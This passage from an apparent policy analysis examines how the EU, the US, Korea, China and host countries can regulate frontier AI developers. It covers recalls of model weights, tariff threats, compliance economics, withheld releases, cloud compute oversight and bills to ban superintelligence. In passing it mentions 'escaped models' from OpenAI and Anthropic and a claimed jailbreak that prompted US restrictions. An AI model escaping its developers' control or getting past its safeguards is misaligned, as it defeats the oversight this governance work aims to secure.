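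Article 93 nevertheless allows the Commission to request a recall. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, as getting a system returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. These measures don't work well for model weights. Returning a file doesn't remove the copies, and a developer normally can't disable a model on somebody else's computer. The Hangzhou company could take down its download page, ask public repositories to do the same and ask users to delete their copies. Large businesses would probably agree, and fewer new users would find the model. A recall would therefore have some value, but the people most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to delete it.

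The Berlin commissioner's annual report describes a similar difficulty with personal data. Removing someone's data from a trained language model can require deleting the model and, after publication, every copy, unless retraining can make the model "unlearn" the data. The report concludes that an objection made before training must be effective. The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities, so the Commission's best opportunity to act is between the developer's notification, which can fall due during training, and the release of the weights. An interim order in that period could prevent the release if the Commission found an apparent infringement, the order was lawful and the developer obeyed it.

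After a model is released, the Commission and national authorities can still use the separate rules for AI systems to act against businesses in the EU that build products on it. They can do very little about a copy that someone runs privately.

### American trade threats

The companies that are easiest to fine have offices and large revenues in Europe, but many of them are American, so fining them can cause political conflict with the United States. In September 2025, after the Commission had fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology, President Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. A few weeks earlier, the Commission had responded to another tariff threat by saying that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic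 activity on its territory.

On 21 July 2026, Stanciuc reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress wanted a Section 301 investigation into the EU's digital markets and digital services laws. Two days later, the Commission fined Google another €890 million. The next day, Trump announced an investigation, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and asserted that the penalties against American companies would be "entirely reversed", according to Superville and Binkley (2026) in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*.

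Feng (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, summarises the reasons the Commission gave when it announced the fine. According to the Commission, Google had favoured its own services in search results and had kept app developers from directing users to cheaper offers elsewhere. Google had 60 days to change this or face further fines. Feng also quotes Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist, who points out that tariffs could hurt European exporters that have little to do with technology. The tariff threat is effective because Google's fine goes into a public budget, while a winemaker or a car manufacturer could lose its American customers over the fine and would complain to its own government.

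None of these fines was imposed under the AI Act, but some American critics make a similar complaint about it. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act burdens American firms disproportionately and could weaken the United States in its competition with China. American firms do bear much of the cost, because they are the leading suppliers of models to Europe. The Act isn't discriminatory for that reason, since a French developer with the same model would have the same duties. But the US government can make a Section 301 finding even without discrimination, if it considers a foreign practice unreasonable and a burden on American commerce.

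American tariff threats haven't stopped the European Commission from fining Google, or from questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped models. The threats could still affect how large a fine the Commission chooses, or how long it spends on discussions first. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. The Commission may run less risk of American tariffs by fining a Chinese developer with no European assets, but it has little prospect of collecting the money.

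## Do foreign developers comply, or do they leave the market?

The Commission can't easily collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, so a foreign developer's compliance depends largely on how much it wants European customers. If it wants them, it can follow the EU's rules everywhere or make a separate version for Europe. Otherwise it can withdraw. Most leading American developers have stayed. When they have held back a model, it has usually been because of data-protection law rather than the AI Act.

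### How one market's rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. A multinational company has to meet EU rules to sell in the EU, and it often finds it cheaper to meet them everywhere than to run two product lines. The EU's rules then shape products in countries that never adopted them. Bradford gives five conditions for this:

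- *Market size.* The market is too valuable for companies to give up.
- *Regulatory capacity.* The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- *Stringency.* The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies would already meet them.
- *Inelastic targets.* The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, rather than to something mobile, such as capital.
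- *Indivisibility.* Companies find it impractical or expensive to keep one standard for this market and another for the rest.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, were the first to fully apply this theory to AI. They worked from the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had no special rules for general-purpose models. They thought the effect was likely for some of these models, depending on whether the final Act covered them, which it does, and whether compliance required changes early in development.

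Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that Bradford treats compliance as agreement with European values, when companies comply because disobedience is expensive. This is a fair point about legitimacy, but it doesn't weaken Bradford's prediction, which already depends on costs.

### The conditions applied to frontier models

The EU is a large market for AI, though its exact size isn't known. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that the EU had at least 15% of the AI market, based on Europe's share of worldwide AI spending in 2021 (about 20%), the EU's share of the software market (about 22%) and its share of the world economy (15%). Mei and Broyde report that one leading developer, Meta, earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe. That figure includes countries outside the EU, and nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising,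 so it doesn't show how much Meta's models earn in the EU.

Siegmann and Anderljung were unsure whether regulators would have enough staff, since the Commission had estimated that each member state would hire only 1 to 25 more people. The final Act gives supervision of general-purpose models to the AI Office, which helps. But the EU can still get access to a model late, as Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

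EU rules can change what developers do even if they are stricter than other governments' rules on only some points. The EU requires a copyright policy, which California's SB 53 does not, and its strictest duties apply to smaller models than SB 53 covers. A developer that already complies with SB 53 therefore still has to make some changes for Europe.

A developer can move its training to another country, but it can't move its customers. The AI Act's test depends on the customers, so it meets the fourth condition well. But if EU rules made a model noticeably worse, customers outside Europe could switch to a competitor's model, which would give the developer a strong reason not to apply the rules there.

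Whether a developer can keep two standards depends on the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for a change near the start of development, such as removing works from the training data to respect copyright opt-outs, which may force a company to maintain two separate models. A late change, such as adding a filter to a chatbot's answers, is much cheaper. Tesla, for example, used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe without changing its cars elsewhere. The AI Act's documentation duties hardly allow a fork, because a risk assessment written for EU regulators describes the same weights that customers use in other countries.

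### The decision to stay or leave

A developer that cares only about money will stay in the EU and comply if

*profit from the EU market > added cost of complying + expected penalties.*

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Suppose the example company earns 15% of its $2 billion revenue in the EU, or $300 million a year. It has already paid for training, so its profit from staying is this revenue minus the cost of serving European customers. If that cost is half the revenue, the EU market is worth $150 million a year. Suppose complying costs $20 million a year, and the company still has a 5% chance each year of the maximum $60 million fine, which adds an expected cost of $3 million. The total of $23 million is much less than $150 million, so the company stays.

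The developer would break even if the EU brought in $46 million, or 2.3% of its revenue. If the EU brought in only 1% of its revenue, the developer would make $10 million there, so it would leave.

The $20 million is a guess. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing an AI system or model into compliance, and of up to 17% added to development costs. The 17% comes from work on high-risk AI systems and is probably too high for a model provider, but it is useful for testing a high-cost case. The company's training run took about 209 million chip-hours, which would cost $418 million at an assumed $2 an hour, and 17% of that is $71 million. If the company trained one such model a year, it would break even with 7.4% of its revenue coming from the EU, half the share assumed here.

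The company could also stay and ignore the rules. If this raised its yearly chance of the maximum fine to 30%, the expected fine would be $18 million. Complying costs $23 million, so the fine alone wouldn't make the company comply. But a 30% chance of also losing the EU market for a year would add $45 million, a stronger deterrent than the fine, and complying would then be cheaper. A company with little revenue and no assets in the EU might still do best to keep selling until it is forced to stop.

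### One version or two

A company that stays in the EU market must decide what to sell elsewhere. In Siegmann and Anderljung's calculation, it sells the EU-compliant product everywhere if that product earns more outside the EU than a separate one would, minus the extra cost of maintaining two products.

The example company earns a profit of $850 million a year outside the EU, if its margin is the same there. Suppose a filter would satisfy an EU rule, but using it everywhere would drive away 0.2% of the company's non-EU business and lose it $1.7 million in profit. If the company can switch the filter on for European accounts alone for $1 million, it will make a separate version for Europe.

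If the company had to retrain the model without copyrighted works whose owners had opted out, the second training run would cost $418 million, more than the company earns in Europe in two years. It would train a separate model for Europe only if each model stayed on sale for several years. Otherwise, it would either sell the compliant model everywhere or leave the EU. The EU market is worth $127 million a year to the company after other compliance costs, so the company would leave if the compliant model reduced its profits elsewhere by more than about 15%.

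Early forking therefore makes it more likely that a European rule will spread worldwide, but also that the developer will leave Europe.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The list of companies that signed the Code of Practice gives a rough idea of who intends to stay. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

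Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", PPC Land reported. Meta gave up an easier way to show compliance, but it stayed in the market and is still subject to the Act. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the early signatories, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent are still not on the Commission's list.

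The signatures are weak evidence of a Brussels effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, so they might have done some of what they promised anyway.

### Models that came late or not at all

The best evidence on withheld models is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26%.

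The two markets had 68 such cases between them. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these mainly to regulation, above all to data-protection rules on training with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of the delays. Comparison with the UK helps explain the pattern, since the UK has similar data-protection law but no AI Act. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate of delays to more aggressive enforcement of data-protection law and slower clarification of how it applies to language models. But the Act's duties for models applied during only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers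 later.

Some delays affected only part of the market. Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days after the American launch, but European developers got API access on the same day as American ones. Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or the UK.

The study doesn't cover Chinese developers, and companies have also held back products and features for various reasons:

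- *Data protection.* Google postponed its chatbot Bard in 2023, which CEPA, a think tank, gives as an example of the difficulty of complying with the GDPR. In June 2024 Meta delayed its AI assistant in Europe. According to Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta blamed requests from the Irish data-protection regulator about training on public Facebook and Instagram posts.
- *Competition law.* Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. Euronews (2025) reports that technology companies often give this law as the main reason for late launches.
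- *The AI Act.* Companies do mention it, as Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, notes, but usually alongside the other two laws.

A company's stated reason for delaying a product in Europe may not be its real one. CEPA reports that many European policymakers think companies delay products to make a political point, while the companies say they are only being cautious. The fall in delays doesn't show who is right, because companies would also launch sooner if they had learned how to comply or if European revenue had become more important to them.

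### Licences that exclude the EU

A company that publishes its weights can refuse to license them in the EU. Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. CoinGeek blamed the AI Act. Meta complained generally of unpredictable regulation, and its dispute with the Irish regulator suggests that data protection mattered more than the Act.

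Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, both multimodal, under terms that don't license them to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. But the restriction doesn't apply to end users of products that contain the models. A firm in Singapore may therefore build an assistant on Llama 4 and sell it in Lyon, but a firm based in Lyon may not build one. The restriction does little to protect European users, and it probably isn't the clear exclusion of the Union market that the Commission's guidelines require.

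The Chinese company Tencent goes further in its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator released in December 2024. The licence doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and forbids using the model's output there. Tencent doesn't explain the exclusions in the licence. AI legislation can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea's AI law was not yet in force and the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act.

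These exclusions fit the inequality. A developer that gives its model away earns little or nothing directly from European downloads, so even a small compliance cost or legal risk can outweigh the benefit of staying. Meta faces a larger risk because its advertising revenue would count towards the maximum fine.

Companies that sell AI services can try to withdraw only partly from the EU market. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes a "human wrapper", in which a company runs its AI outside the EU, staff there use it to make decisions, and only the decisions are sent to the EU. This could suit a recruitment consultancy but not a developer that sells access to its model. The company might also have to meet the Act's demands to satisfy its customers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes how European clients can put those demands into questionnaires, warranties and audit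 clauses, even for suppliers that the Act may not cover.

### The 2026 cases

In September 2026 Google blocked Gemini Spark, which carries out tasks on the web for its users, across the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Google gave no reason, according to *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026). Data-protection law is a more likely reason than the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act, because neither act applies in Switzerland or the UK, but both countries have data-protection laws similar to the GDPR. Google may also just have wanted to launch in America first.

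The year's most dramatic interruption in access came from US government action, not European law. In June the government restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off access for everyone, saying it could not reliably comply, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that the government acted three days after Fable 5's public release and cited a claimed jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States. GovAI concludes that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

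The Anthropic case also shows what can happen when a company can't tell which customers a rule covers. Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to be cheap to identify these customers, because a company can check their internet address or app store. Those checks work for a rule based on location, but a restriction on foreign nationals is much harder to apply because a French citizen in Chicago has an American internet address.

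### When several markets ask for the same thing

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Under Article 4, it applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This effects test looks wider than the EU's requirement that a provider place a model on the market. Article 36 requires AI companies without an address or office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative if they have yearly revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea.

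The example company would meet the first threshold, so it would need a representative if it served Korean users. The maximum fine for not appointing one is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would hardly affect the company's decision. The low cost of complying and the desire for good relations with the regulator are more likely reasons for it to comply.

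China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Like the AI Act, the measures apply because a service is offered, but they also regulate how its model is trained, for example by requiring lawful sources of data. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese law, Article 20 allows the internet regulator to have others take "technical measures" against it, such as blocking it, so the regulator doesn't need to collect a fine from the foreign developer.

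If several markets accept the same compliance work, a company can spread the cost over all of them. Suppose five small markets each bring the example company 1% of its revenue and $10 million in profit. If each market required $20 million in separate compliance work and added $3 million in expected penalties, the company would leave all five. But if they all accepted the same tests and documents, it would pay the $20 million only once. With $15 million in expected penalties, its total cost would be $35 million against $50 million in profit, so it would stay in all five.

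The company's existing duties also lower its break-even point. If complying with California's framework halved its cost of complying in the EU, it would break even with 1.3% of its revenue coming from the EU instead of 2.3%. Korea's safety duties for the largest models start at 10^26 FLOP, close to the threshold in California and New York, so the same developers will often prepare similar risk assessments for all three.

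China's rules don't combine with the others as easily. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and services open to the public that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with regulators. An American developer would need a separate version for China even if it already complied everywhere else. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there, although their own policies and American security concerns are also reasons.

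### What withdrawal leaves behind

Critics of market-placement rules can object that a model still exists after its developer withdraws from the market. The strength of this objection depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or mishandles personal data, keeping it out of France protects people there quite well. Most of the releases withheld so far fall under data-protection law, where the objection is weaker. When Meta paused its training on European users' posts, those users got some of the protection the regulator wanted.

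Withdrawal protects people much less from harms that cross borders. Someone in another country can still use the withdrawn model to break into a hospital's computers in Lyon. The AI Office would also know less about the model, because it wouldn't get the developer's documents or incident reports. The hospital's defenders might be worse off too. CEPS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that a preview version of Mythos completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. A European company without such a model would find it harder to spot its own weaknesses before an attacker did.

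The EU's defenders can reply that few developers withdraw completely, and that those who stay often change the model for everyone. For example, a measure that secures the model's weights for European customers also secures them everywhere else. This is a good reply as long as complying costs less than the market is worth. The example company would spend up to $150 million a year to keep its European business, which would pay for a great deal of testing and paperwork. But it would not give up a model that earned $850 million a year elsewhere unless governments threatened profits larger than those it could still make in the remaining markets.

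## What can the country that hosts the training do instead?

The threat of losing the EU market can't always stop the example company, which would rather lose its European customers than give up a model that earns far more elsewhere. Country B, where the company trains the model, has leverage even if the company has no customers there. Its officials can enter the data centre with a warrant, and its grid operator can cut the power.

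### Control over the data centre

A host state can require notice or a licence before a training run begins. During the run it can send inspectors, have experts test the unfinished model, and order the operator to stop. At that stage no customers depend on the model, and the developer hasn't published any weights.

A training-location rule also covers models that nobody will sell. To regulate the example company's second, internal model, B would only have to show that the company trained it in B. The EU can also require developers to give notice during training, but only if they plan to sell in Europe. New York's law covers models developed in the state, but it mostly requires documents.

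Stopping a training run may not end it, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which hold the current weights and whatever else the training software needs to resume. At roughly 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of the example company's model takes up 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send abroad in about three hours. If B cut the power on day 60, the company could continue from its last checkpoint in another country, provided it had a data centre ready there. To be effective, an order would also have to forbid copying the checkpoints, and arrive before the company had copied them.

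A licence before training is limited because there is no model to test yet, so the authority has to judge from the planned compute and the developer's earlier models and security practices. Tests during the run give better evidence. For example, B could let the company train up to 10^26 FLOP, which it would reach on the 29th day, and require a test of the checkpoint before the run continued.

### The US order of 2023

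The United States took a first step in this direction with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. This applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

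Anyone with a computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power if it had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second in one data centre. If the example company's chips sustain 40% of their maximum speed, a hundred thousand of them have a maximum of exactly 10^20, so a cluster like the one in country B would have been just large enough to report. But the order required only reports, so a company didn't need permission to start a run or to continue one after a worrying test.

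A separate part of the order covered foreigners who rent American computers. It required cloud companies to check these customers' identities and to tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). This requirement depended more on who ran the computers than on where they were. An American operator of the data centre in country B would probably have had to report the example company's training run, even though neither the company nor the chips were in the United States.

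The Commerce Department proposed rules for the cloud checks in January 2024 and for regular reports from developers in September 2024. It hadn't finalized either set when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. An order Trump had signed in January 2021 still called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but it didn't mention reports on AI training.

### Regulating through cloud providers

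Heim and colleagues wanted to use the order as the basis for a much larger scheme. They compare cloud companies to banks, which governments already require to identify customers, keep records and block illegal payments. A cloud company would protect its customers' models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers are doing, and cut off those that break the rules. It might, for instance, refuse to rent chips to an unlicensed developer. An AI company that owns its data centres would have the same duties, since otherwise it could avoid them by claiming not to be a customer.

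Much of the information needed to estimate how much computation a training run used already exists. For the example company's run, the operator in country B would bill for about 209 million chip-hours. A chip with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, so the bill alone puts an upper limit of about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP on the run. Data on how busy the chips were would bring the estimate down towards the true figure of 3 × 10^26. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also distinguish a large training run from a finished model answering users' requests.

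Providers can't check which data a model trains on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the developer's code and data. Better "confidential computing" might one day let developers prove such facts while keeping everything else secret. For now, a provider can tell a regulator that a big training run is happening and roughly how big it is, but the regulator has to get the rest from the developer.

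A customer could also hide the size of a run by splitting it among providers. If the example company rented a quarter of its computing from each of four providers, each would see 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold in the 2023 order. Google has reported training its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, although Heim and colleagues later wrote, in 2024, that training a large system required chips in the same place, which would make splitting impractical. Coordinating unrelated providers is harder than coordinating one company's own data centres, but a sound rule would still require customers to declare the total for the whole run and let regulators compare providers' records.

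The paper describes its scheme as a conceptual model rather than a blueprint. It also warns that AI work might move to countries with laxer oversight unless many governments adopt the scheme together. The United States had begun only the part about foreign customers, and the revocation stopped most of that.

### Bills to pause or ban training

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would go far beyond reporting. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on advanced systems, which the bill's summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations.

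The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.

The bill therefore combines a training-location rule with a market-placement rule, and in places goes further than either. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a banned system, even internally. The word "fund" could make an American investor liable for funding a laboratory abroad that neither trains nor sells anything in the United States.

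The ban would also cover any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason objects that the bill's sponsors say today's models have some of these traits, so the bill would outlaw models already in use. This objection is strong, and it also makes the charter system look rather odd, because few frontier developers would have anything left for the department to charter.

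Under the bill, violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Some employees of leading AI companies support it, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December 2026. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only AI that builds better AI.

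Sanders had tried another form of control in March 2026, with a bill that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would also let the Energy Department inspect AI data centres and demand documents from them, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which records no progress after the bill went to committee. A ban on construction is easy to check but very crude, since it would still allow frontier models to be trained in existing data centres while blocking a new one meant for something harmless.

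In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent systems, with fines or imprisonment for offenders. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban, which makes sense for a country where relatively little frontier training happens.

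### Which countries have the computers

Few countries could make much use of a training-location rule. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in a dataset of some 500 AI clusters compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and China had about 15%. These shares are rough, because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since.

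Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins surveyed where public cloud companies offer AI chips. As summarised in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), they divide the world into a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. In June 2025, The New York Times published data from the Oxford researchers showing AI data centres in only 32 countries. A survey of public clouds misses computers that companies keep for themselves, including some of the largest clusters, so it shows which countries have no capacity more reliably than which have the most.

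A country in the Compute Desert would have nobody to license, however strict its licensing law. A country in the Compute South could regulate the servers that run a model, but not how the developer made it. Both would depend on the countries that host training for any control before a model is finished.

On the other hand, because computing is so concentrated, very few governments would have to agree. If Epoch AI's sample is at all representative, the United States and China together could cover around nine-tenths of the relevant computing. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". But Roll Call reported that President Trump had that week repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI as a race that America was winning.

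Other hosts have similar incentives on a smaller scale. A host gets the construction work, the tax revenue and perhaps some influence over the developer, while most of the people a dangerous model could harm live elsewhere. Hosts are therefore unlikely to regulate training as strictly as everyone else would like. Casar reports that people in the industry, among others, have resisted a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

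### What it costs to move a training run

If country B introduced strict rules, the example company could train in another country. Moving the data would be easy, because 50 trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 200 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under two days. If a vacant data centre elsewhere charged 10% more than the $418 million assumed for the run, moving would add about $42 million to the cost.

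A vacant data centre with a hundred thousand suitable chips may be hard to find, though, and building one would be expensive. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware in Colossus, a 200,000-chip cluster in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's xAI, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power. At the same rate, a cluster half that size would cost $3.5 billion and need 150 megawatts, not counting the building.

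Building times for data centres vary widely. xAI says it had the first 100,000 chips running after 122 days, but it used an existing factory and brought in gas turbines for power. The International Energy Agency gave two to three years as a normal time for a data centre in 2025, and four to eight years for a new transmission line in advanced economies. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that limits on power, cooling and connections keep developers from moving computing freely. Developers would therefore find it hard to avoid regulation by moving to a country with no AI law but a weak grid.

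The limited supply of chips is another obstacle to moving training abroad, and governments can restrict it further. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting exports of advanced chips to most countries. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, just before its main requirements were due to take effect. Sanders's moratorium bill would block exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable safety laws. A developer could still move to such a country, but it would have to rely on the chips already there.

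Suppose country B required a safety review that cost the company $20 million and delayed its training run by three months, and that each month of delay cost another $20 million. Staying would cost $80 million. If the company could rent a vacant data centre elsewhere for an extra $42 million, it would leave. If it first had to wait a year for somebody to build one, the delay alone would cost $240 million, so it would stay and accept the review. A host can therefore ask for much more while chips and power are scarce than when there is spare capacity abroad.

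### Country B without an AI law

Country B can physically stop the example company's run but probably lacks the legal authority. Its officials could try laws on electricity, building safety or national security. A court might reasonably object that a law about overloaded power lines doesn't let the government stop a run because it fears the model. If B first learned of the run on the day it began, its parliament would have 87 days to pass a better law.

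A modest law would give B some control. It could require data centre operators to identify any customer renting enough chips to pass 10^26 FLOP, notify the government before the run starts, and keep records of the computing used. It could also allow inspectors to pause a run and forbid copying of the checkpoints during the pause. Most of these duties should fall on the operator, because it can't move its data centre abroad. The operator would still object, because its customers could take their training runs to another country.

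It is less certain that B would want such a law. B may have offered the operator cheap land and power to attract customers like this one, and it would bear only a small part of any worldwide harm. If B did not act, other governments could partly make up for it by using their own links to the company or the operator, and a state that controls the supply of chips could make further exports to B depend on basic oversight.

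Any new law in B would come too late for the first model, which the company has finished and copied elsewhere. The second model still runs in B's data centre, so the law could cover it while it stays there. But the company could send that model's weights abroad in an afternoon and rent the chips to run it, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.
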